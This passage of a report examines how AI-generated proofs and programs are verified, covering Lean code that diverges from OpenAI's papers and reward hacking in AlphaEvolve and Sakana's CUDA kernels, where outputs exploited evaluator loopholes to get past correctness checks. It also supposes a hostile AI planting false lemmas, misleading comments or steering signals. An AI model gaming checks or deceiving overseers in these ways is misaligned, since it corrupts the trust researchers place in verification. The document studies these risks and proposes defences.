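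The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, mathematicians still have no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It seems odd not to call an argument a proof when a computer has checked every step, but they are right that the release gave mathematicians very little of what they usually want from a proof.

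The mathematician Terence Tao calls the missing work digestion. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written on the day of the release, ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe idealized fluids, came first, followed by a rougher one about the Navier-Stokes equations, which also include friction, and then the Riemann proof. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but thought having a human author to ask would help. That help is limited because Alpöge is still learning large parts of the proof himself.

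Tao had made a more general case for digestion in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. He said that journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, and that AI is making proofs abundant. He wanted mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about explaining, refereeing and publishing results. He thought the most valuable step was to give a result its "right proof rather than its first proof".

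Tao (2026) also thought an undigested solution could do damage, and in September he gave the Navier-Stokes problem as an example. Weather forecasters and engineers already simulate fluids well and don't need the answer, so much of the problem's value lay in ideas that would help with later problems. He thought a mostly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

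By late November, several people had begun to work through the Riemann proof, mostly with AI's help. The table compares their versions with Alpöge's.

| Version | Who produced it | Length | Can Lean check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Alpöge with Claude | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Unpublished draft | Alpöge with Claude | About 60,000 pages | No |
| Readable code | Sernau and colleagues with Claude | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
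| Compact code | Sernau and colleagues with Claude | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Exposition | Claude, Codex and Gemini, directed by Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages | No |
| Shorter account | Claude, directed by Jimmie Adriazola | 73 pages | No |

AI drafted both of the versions that a mathematician could finish reading in a week, and Lean can't check their prose. The release had kept AI-written argument away from the people who certified the proof, but within days people wanted an explanation, and AI-written argument returned. This prose can mislead even if every theorem in it is true. It can make one idea look central and another look like a technicality, and number theorists will use it to decide what to learn and what to work on next. According to McBurnett, Tao calls AI's record at exposition so far "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting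 ones. There is no sign that Claude has steered anyone on purpose, but a habit like that could also mislead readers.

Digestion can also protect people, because a rewrite discards most of the first generator's choices, including any hidden text, and because mathematicians who come to understand the proof no longer depend on an AI's account of it. The protection is weaker if the same model does the rewriting, as Claude did for Sernau. Rubinstein used models from three companies, which makes a shared hidden aim less likely. Adriazola's account lists exactly which steps are taken on trust, and Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof that links to the Lean code line by line. Readers who doubt an explanation can use the map to find the code behind it, but they must still judge whether the explanation describes that code correctly.

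## OpenAI's mathematics papers and the Lean code beside them

On October 6, 2026, six weeks before Alpöge released his Riemann proof as code without a paper, OpenAI released 722 papers that an internal AI model had written. Fewer than half came with Lean code. Readers could follow the arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, but Lean had checked only the code, and in many cases the code doesn't match the prose.

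### 722 papers on 372 problems

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Many groups contain several papers. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 73 theoretical computer science papers in 40 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

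One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Four papers in the same release cite this result, which Alpöge's proof has since superseded. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other papers from the release.

When papers depend on each other like this, one mistake can invalidate several. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI had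 warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### What the Lean code covers

Leech and colleagues estimated that 42% of the papers had a complete Lean certificate, but added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard estimated that around 45% had some Lean code. He wrote on his blog, Xena, that people still hadn't worked through his four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

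Buzzard did find that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture with no restrictions. The conjecture dates from 1960 and concerns multiplicity, a number that measures how badly a geometric shape fails to be smooth at a point. The main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement", but someone told that "the Lech paper comes with Lean code" would probably think that Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

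OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", not all of them, with more to follow. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of them were finished. Readers can easily lose track of which theorem the code proves. *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on every group with a formalization in the release, but a group can contain several papers, and the badge doesn't show which of their theorems Lean has checked.

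The zeta function paper is a much better case. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so an expert can quickly confirm that Lean checked the main result. But the check doesn't show that the argument in the 199-page paper is correct.

### A wrong proof and a correct translation

Many people would assume that if an AI translates a written proof into Lean and Lean accepts it, the written proof must be right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this is a mistake. Their simplest example is about the polynomial

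p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. This is true, but the three mathematicians wrote a deliberately bad proof of it:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative.

The factorization is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals (−1) × 1² = −1. The reason is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

They gave this proof to the language model GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked it to write the argument as Lean code that compiles. The model worked out the correct factorization,

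p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

and proved the theorem from that. A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1, so the product can't be negative either. Lean accepted the code, as it should have. But anyone who knew only that the model had put the proof into Lean, and that Lean had accepted it, would trust a written proof with two mistakes in it.

The usual way of formalizing a written proof tends to hide mistakes in it, even when the AI isn't deceptive. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the formal statement, but nothing checks whether the code follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

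The AI may also change a correct argument. In another example, the model received a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to more convenient coordinates, and it returned a shorter correct proof without that step.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI had announced that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean formalization of the result.

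One lemma in the paper is about undoing a derivative. Take a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that anything leaving on the right comes back on the left. Let N be the operation of differentiating in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ the operation that reverses it. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The estimate in the paper is

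‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest theorem in the Lean code gives

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K are constants that don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the answer, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the code uses m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. Ignoring constant factors:

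1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Differentiating m times multiplies that by up to |k|ᵐ.
3. Reversing N multiplies it by up to |k|.
4. What remains is |k|ᵐ⁺¹ ÷ |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = |k|⁻³.

The number of frequencies at a distance of about n from zero grows in proportion to n, so together they contribute about n × n⁻³ = n⁻². The sum of n⁻² over all n is finite, so the estimate works. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets |k|⁻⁴, whose sum is also finite.

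Four derivatives are enough by this calculation, so the paper's estimate looks right and the mismatch looks harmless, but Lean has checked only the weaker estimate. Suppose a sequence of functions has derivatives up to order four that all stay below 1, while the fifth derivatives grow without limit. With m = 0, the paper's lemma gives one bound for the whole sequence but the Lean theorem doesn't, so it would be wrong to cite that bound as checked in Lean.

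A second mismatch, harder to dismiss, comes at a later step, where the paper bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of how much two flows differ. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's bound can't be recovered from it by substitution alone. The paper's argument also cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the code uses an easier version of that theorem, presumably because it was simpler to prove in Lean.

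Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They object that the code doesn't support the lemmas and intermediate arguments in the paper, which they say need the same peer review as any others. They didn't examine the Lean code for OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations in the same detail, but they expect to find substantial mismatches there too.

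In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reach a similar view of the October papers. They write that many of the paper-and-code pairs "diverge in subtle or significant ways" and that most of the write-ups are impenetrable. They have little doubt that the Navier-Stokes result is correct, but they find its written proof "mostly incomprehensible", so they are relying on the code and hardly at all on the paper.

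### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide whether any given computer program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is harder still.

They imagine a textbook that lists polynomial equations, each containing a number n and at least nine other unknowns. For one equation, the textbook defines n* as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that, obviously,

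(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

That is true of any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then n* doesn't exist, and neither does r. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether n* exists, even with a machine that solves the halting problem. They can make the task harder without limit with more complicated definitions.

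Lean won't necessarily expose the mistake. Take the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In the code, n* is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the textbook's definition gives n* no value. The arbitrary value that Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1 could cause the same problem.

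This result has fairly little bearing on ordinary papers. It rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every possible text, including texts built to be undecidable. Programmers face the same kind of limit and still prove that particular programs stop. Most authors show that an object exists before they use it. A translator who can't tell whether an object exists can ask the author or write "suppose n* exists" as an explicit assumption in the code.

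The theory doesn't explain the Navier-Stokes mismatches either, because noticing that a 4 has become a 5 doesn't require solving the halting problem. The mismatches more likely arose because the acceptance test passes any code that compiles.

A project at Meta is better evidence that faithful translation is hard in practice. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta said it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked through them for the Lean community and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AIs to check that the translations were faithful.

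Alternatively, an AI could write the paper last, by translating the finished Lean proof into English. Such a paper would probably match the code more closely, but somebody would still have to check the translation, just as somebody would have to check the explanations of a second AI that interprets an oracle's answers.

### Trusting the code and learning from the prose

Besides the main theorem, mathematicians look in a paper's prose for lemmas to reuse and methods to try on their own problems. If they trust the paper because Lean accepted the code, they may also trust lemmas that Lean never checked.

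Suppose one of those lemmas is false. The main theorem is still true, because the code proves it another way, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. A second researcher then uses the lemma in a new paper. The mistake will probably be found if that paper comes with its own Lean proof. Otherwise it can spread as OpenAI's sign error spread to two other papers, except that readers will now think a proof checker has verified the lemma.

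A hostile AI could exploit this by proving a true theorem, which passes the verifier, and putting a false lemma in the accompanying paper. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's model did this, and the known mismatches seem to come from taking the easiest route to code that compiles.

The model could also influence mathematicians through its choice of which problems to solve. It received about 4,000 problems and at least partly solved 372. If it could have solved any of them and chose which 372 to answer, that choice could convey about 1,780 bits. The true figure is surely far lower, since most of the others were presumably too hard, but, as with the one-bit box, outsiders can't tell a failure from a refusal. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

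Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems too harsh for the theorem itself, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But it is fair when readers trust the lemmas in the paper on Lean's authority, because Lean never checked those lemmas.

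### How mathematicians are responding

OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, and says it will pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. Clearer papers won't be enough for some mathematicians. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The advisory group that OpenAI consulted had also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and OpenAI declined.

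Buzzard refuses to read AI-written mathematics until someone has formalized it. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he describes receiving a 12-page AI-written paper in July 2026 that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. He asked for Lean code instead, and four hours later he had 1,076 lines written by another model. In under five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and matched the paper's claim, and that the proof compiled.

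His caution seems justified, because AI-written prose had misled him days before. He had asked two language models to write an exposition of a topic from classic papers, and he read it without noticing a false claim. A formalization tool found the claim and gave an explicit counterexample. That is much more useful than silently replacing the bad argument, as the model did with the cubic. People who use AI to formalize a paper could ask it to report every step it has to change.

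Buzzard's policy works especially well for a counterexample, since the main news is that one exists. It also works for a paper like the one on Lech's conjecture, because anyone reading the formal statement will see that it is only a corollary. But the policy doesn't help someone who wants to learn a new method, because few people can learn one from thousands of lines of code.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a blogger who found most or all of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. The blogger adds that "Lance", presumably the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, asked Claude to rewrite the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Claude produced a better-written version, and the blogger wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

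A clear version saves readers a lot of time and may help them notice mistakes that the original obscured. But a clear explanation also makes a false lemma easier to believe, and a model that works from the paper alone can copy the lemma even though the code avoids it.

Asking a second model where the paper and the code differ is probably safer. Bastounis and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra Ultra, which took a little over three minutes to describe each of the two Navier-Stokes mismatches and pointed to the relevant pages and code. A person can check such a report by comparing the two passages, without trusting the model. A report of no differences is weaker evidence, because the model may have missed them.

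Authors may use AI in their submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, but each submission must include a video in which one of them explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

Under the rule, at least one person has to learn the argument well enough to present it, and that person may notice a lemma that makes no sense. OpenAI would have had to find a presenter for its October papers, since each lists only "OpenAI" as its author. But an author who learned the argument from an AI's write-up can repeat its mistakes fluently on camera. Friedman cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who won't believe a claim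 unless forced to. A skeptic watching a video can't stop the author at the false lemma and ask for a proof.

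## Programs selected by score at Google DeepMind and Sakana AI

In a score-only pipeline, an AI writes programs without having to explain them, and a computer runs each one, measures how well it does and keeps the best. A persuasive write-up doesn't affect which programs are kept. Google has chosen some of the software in its data centers this way. But people still read the winning programs and their scores. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made common AI calculations 10 to 100 times faster. It apologized within days because some of the programs had got around the test.

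### Evolving a program

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that AlphaEvolve later grew out of. It works in a loop:

1. People write an evaluator, which runs a program and returns a score, and a simple program to start from.
2. The system picks two earlier programs, favoring high scores, and shows them to a language model as "version 0" and "version 1", with the better one last.
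3. The model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs version 2. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the system discards it. Otherwise it stores the program with its score.
5. The loop starts again, about a million times for the results in the paper.

The language model itself never changes. Its programs improve only because it sees better and better examples.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. The goal is to find the largest possible one. Lines may wrap around the edges, so three different points are on a line exactly when their sum in each coordinate is a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would put three points on a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

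In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger cap set than any known before, with 512 points, though only four of 140 runs reached that size. The result is very easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can go through all 130,816 pairs and look up whether the third point is in the set. The check uses only whole numbers, and anyone can repeat it on a laptop.

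FunSearch wrote a function that gives each of the grid's 6,561 points a priority. The researchers' code then built the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that didn't complete a line. A bad priority function could therefore lead to a small set but not an invalid one, unless it tampered with the code around it.

### A symmetry in the winning code

The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know the constant C. The set of 512 points shows that C is at least 512 to the power ⅛, or about 2.18. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set in 12 dimensions that raised the best known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

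Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program that had produced it. They noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and they checked that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. So they had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. That left far fewer candidates, which let it search in up to 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. FunSearch had added 0.0004 to the bound before anyone read its code, and it added another 0.0018 afterwards. (C could still be as high as about 2.756.)

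Reading the code was clearly a human channel, since it changed what the researchers looked for next. It was fairly safe, because they could test the symmetry themselves and every new set still had to pass the evaluator. But the evaluator couldn't measure what they missed by looking only at symmetric sets. A generator could steer people away from a better construction by giving them a high-scoring program with a pattern that leads elsewhere. There is no reason to suspect FunSearch of this, since it used a fairly weak language model that had little information about the problem beyond the programs in its prompt.

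### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centers

FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) can evolve whole files of several hundred lines, and it needs only thousands of proposals because it uses much better language models. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method until then, from 1969, took 49.

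Google had already used an early version on a more practical problem. Its data centers constantly assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that would waste less. For each machine, let c be the share of the free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of the free memory. The winning rule is

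score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other goals.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The job goes to A, which still has room for another job like it. On B, two such jobs would use all the free cores and leave 64 gigabytes of memory that no other job could use. The last two terms, m/c + c/m, are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would take similar shares of the free cores and memory.

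Google's engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. They tested the winner on recent workloads not used in the search, then rolled it out to every data center. After the rollout, they found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity. The rule had been running for more than a year when Google DeepMind publicly announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

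Novikov and colleagues explain that Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs over a neural network because the rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. The risk was limited because other software had already picked out the machines that could run each job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

The paper reports gains on three other engineering problems, and in each case Google checked the winner in a different way.

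| Task | Reported gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centers | 0.7% of capacity recovered | Unseen workloads, then measurements after launch |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications to train the Gemini models | 23% faster on average, 1% less training time | Input sizes kept out of the search |
| Attention, a core calculation in language models | 32% faster | Random inputs, then human experts |
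| An arithmetic circuit for an AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification methods, then chip designers |

Google is using AlphaEvolve much more widely in 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists 30% fewer errors in finding genetic variants, 20% less unnecessary writing of data in one of Google's main databases, and quantum processor circuits with a tenth of the previous error. A model for planning electricity grids now finds a workable solution over 88% of the time, up from 14%. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July, according to 钟's *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供“进化式代码优化即服务”* (2026).

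Readability seems to matter less for some of these uses. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chip. Using a counterintuitive design can be reasonable for a circuit, because engineers can still check whether it gives the same outputs as the old one. It would be much riskier to use a counterintuitive rule whose effects depend on how thousands of jobs interact.

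### Names, comments and the code itself

An argument has no effect unless the reader understands it, and its wording is part of what convinces them. A program's variable names and comments (notes in the code that the computer skips) don't change what the program does. An evaluator ignores them, but people read both.

The first line of Google's scheduling rule gives c a misleading name, `cpu_residual`. "Residual" normally means what is left over, but c is the share that the job would use up. Among machines where the job would use both resources evenly, so that c equals m, the formula gives higher scores when both are small. It therefore favors the machines with plenty of capacity left, while someone who trusted the name would think it favors those with little. An engineer may well have chosen the name, since AlphaEvolve started from a rule already in use. The name did no harm, because it didn't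 affect the formula that the simulator ran.

Comments can also be wrong. Novikov and colleagues print changes that AlphaEvolve made to the program that searched for better ways to multiply matrices. One comment is an instruction to start with smaller random values, and the next is "Increase scale slightly for better exploration." The code below them multiplies the previous setting by 0.2, making the values one-fifth as large. The second comment is probably left over from an intermediate version, and the scoring would not have removed it.

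A hostile generator could use this freedom to add misleading comments to a high-scoring program. Suppose a scheduling rule slows down one kind of job, and the simulator doesn't measure that. Engineers would be reluctant to delete the term responsible if it carried the comment "prevents memory errors". They could ignore the comment if the rule were as short as Google's, because they could work out what each term does. But many would rely on the comments in a program of several hundred lines, so the generator could persuade them through the code much as it could through a written argument.

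One easy defense works for programs but not for arguments. People can delete every comment, replace every name with a neutral one such as x1 or x2, and run the program again to confirm that the score hasn't changed. This makes the code harder to understand, but whatever people do understand comes from the part that the evaluator tested. The code itself still contains choices. For example, the scheduling rule's four terms can appear in 24 different orders without affecting which machine it picks, which gives about 4.6 bits of harmless choice.

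FunSearch unintentionally discouraged long comments, because among programs with the same scores it favored those with fewer characters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wrote the comments themselves in a program they published for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve has an option to let a second language model grade qualities such as simplicity. With that option on, comments can affect the score, so the verifier can again be persuaded.

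AlphaEvolve proposes circuits in the language hardware engineers already use, which Novikov and colleagues say has the advantage of "fostering trust and simplifying adoption". This trust is reasonable if the engineers use their knowledge of the language to find mistakes in the code, but less so if they trust it merely because it looks like something a good colleague would write.

### Loosely written evaluators

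Six months after the first AlphaEvolve paper, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that they had tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. But it also showed a "cheating phenomenon", their term for finding loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

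One kind of loophole appeared when an evaluator tested a condition at only some points. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible area underneath. The evaluator can't test infinitely many points, so it tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

f(x) = −sin²(10πx).

This function equals 0 at every point the evaluator tests, so it passes. It is negative everywhere else, and its "area" is −½, which beats the best valid answer of 0. The evaluator therefore gives it a record score, although a mathematician would immediately reject it.

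A better evaluator could accept only functions made of straight segments that join the tested points. If such a function isn't negative at the ends of a segment, it can't be negative in between, so testing 11 points would be enough.

Other loopholes came from using cheap, unreliable language models for part of the evaluation. AlphaEvolve also sometimes settled on trivial solutions that scored well but provided no insight. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of verifier strongly affects what the system discovers.

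People therefore have a lot of influence before the search starts. Setting up a problem took the mathematicians a few hours at most on average, but they had clear definitions to work from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to write down and adjusting the rewards until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

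Reviewing the winning programs creates another human channel. People decide which programs count as cheating and change the evaluator, so their decisions affect the test that later programs have to pass. This usually closes loopholes, but if an expert mistakes an exploit for a real discovery, the next evaluator may reward more exploits like it.

How people learned from AlphaEvolve's results depended on whether it produced a single construction or a general program. To find a single good construction, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that searched for one. These programs were hard to interpret, but the mathematicians could still study the constructions, one of which inspired a paper by Tao. To find a pattern that worked for every size, they had AlphaEvolve write a general program and tested it on many sizes at once. For one geometric problem, another AI system, Deep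 Think, then proved the pattern correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In higher dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns customers that AlphaEvolve may exploit rounding errors or test data that has leaked into the search. It recommends keeping the evaluator's random numbers the same, so that a program always gets the same score, and testing the winners afterwards on data kept out of the search. The second precaution is especially important because a program can also fit too closely to a test that never changes.

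### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

Sakana AI's system, the AI CUDA Engineer, was meant to speed up AI models. Most of these models run on graphics chips, and engineers write small programs for the chips, called kernels, in Nvidia's CUDA system. These kernels are unrelated to Lean's kernel. A good CUDA kernel can save a company a lot of money, but few people know how to write one.

The system took an ordinary piece of AI code, had language models translate it into a kernel, and then evolved faster versions. Each kernel had to match the original code's results within a small margin of error, and its score was how much faster it ran. To get the next version, the system showed the models up to five kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest.

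Sakana announced the results in February 2025. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x faster" than standard software. Sakana also released its kernels and described over 17,000 of them as verified. A Twitter user, main_horse, then tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated.

The revised version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) credits main_horse and describes the flaw. The system had exploited how the evaluation code handled memory, which let a kernel avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. Such a kernel could get a very high score for speed without doing the calculation properly.

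In a public correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company made its tests stricter, promised to revise the paper, and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." Its chief executive, David Ha, told *Nikkei Asia* that preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain would double a kernel's speed, well below the 10 to 100 times originally claimed.

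The kernels contained no arguments or appeals, and nothing suggests that the language models meant to deceive Sakana. The researchers believed a wrong number and wrote the persuasive announcement themselves. The language models could not use arguments to persuade a verifier that read no prose, but people still trusted the verifier's results.

The loop makes this sort of mistake likely even when few kernels exploit a flaw. Suppose one kernel in 10,000 does. Sakana's archive contains 30,615 kernels, so the chance that it includes at least one such kernel would be about 95%. That kernel would probably score higher than any legitimate one, and the system would then show it to the language models as the fastest example to learn from. People who look at the best results first would find it at the top.

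A few false scores can also distort an average. If 197 of 200 tasks have real speed-ups of 1.5 times and the other three have fake speed-ups of 100 times, the average is (197 × 1.5 + 3 × 100) ÷ 200, or about 3.0, twice the true figure. The median, which is the middle result when the scores are ranked, stays at 1.5. Sakana's revised paper gives a median speed-up of 1.52 times for the 186 of 250 tasks on which its kernels at least matched the standard software.

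Sakana's researchers found a similar distortion in their own results from a newer system. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used in February. When the researchers left out the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels that cheated had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

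Several of the flaws were in the tasks. In some tasks, the correct answers were tiny numbers. If every correct answer is about 0.000001 and the checker accepts errors of up to 0.00001, a kernel can pass by returning all zeros without doing the calculation. Other tasks included steps that didn't affect the result, so a kernel could leave them out. Such a kernel gives the right answer, but its speed on the test is a poor guide to its speed at real work.

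A real speed-up can also mislead people if it is large only because the original code was very slow. For example, multiplying a matrix by a diagonal one only rescales its rows. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that takes a million multiplications, but code that treats the diagonal matrix as an ordinary one does a billion. A competent programmer would get most of the gain by fixing the original code.

### Stricter tests and outside checks

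FunSearch's cap-set evaluator and Sakana's evaluator both ran programs written by an AI, but the cap-set evaluator's task was far easier because it counted points, which gives an exact result. Sakana's evaluator checked whether two sets of rounded numbers were close enough, then timed a program on a real chip, where other activity can affect the measured time.

Some designers avoid rounding errors by changing what the evaluator accepts. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, its evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to a whole or half number before testing it, so a method that only nearly worked would fail. Google DeepMind's AI agents have since redesigned algorithms for quantum computers. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) presented this work in November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Radar Digital's *Google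 uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents proved the algorithms correct using the proof checker Lean. Proof checkers have bugs too, but a program can't pass one merely by being nearly correct.

Speed can't be proved in the same way, because it depends on the machine, but people can calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. If a chip can move 3 terabytes of data per second and a calculation has to move 3 gigabytes, it needs at least a thousandth of a second. A kernel that seems to finish in a tenth of that time can't be doing the whole calculation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends this comparison. The lab also advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score, because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes old ones and are often harder to detect.

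How much the generated program can access or affect also matters. In FunSearch's cap-set search and Google's scheduler, the AI's code only ranked options that other code had to approve. Sakana's kernels themselves produced the answers, and a flaw involving memory suggests that they weren't properly separated from the code that checked them. It would be safer to run the kernel in one place, copy out its answer, and compare that answer elsewhere with a correct one that the kernel never had access to.

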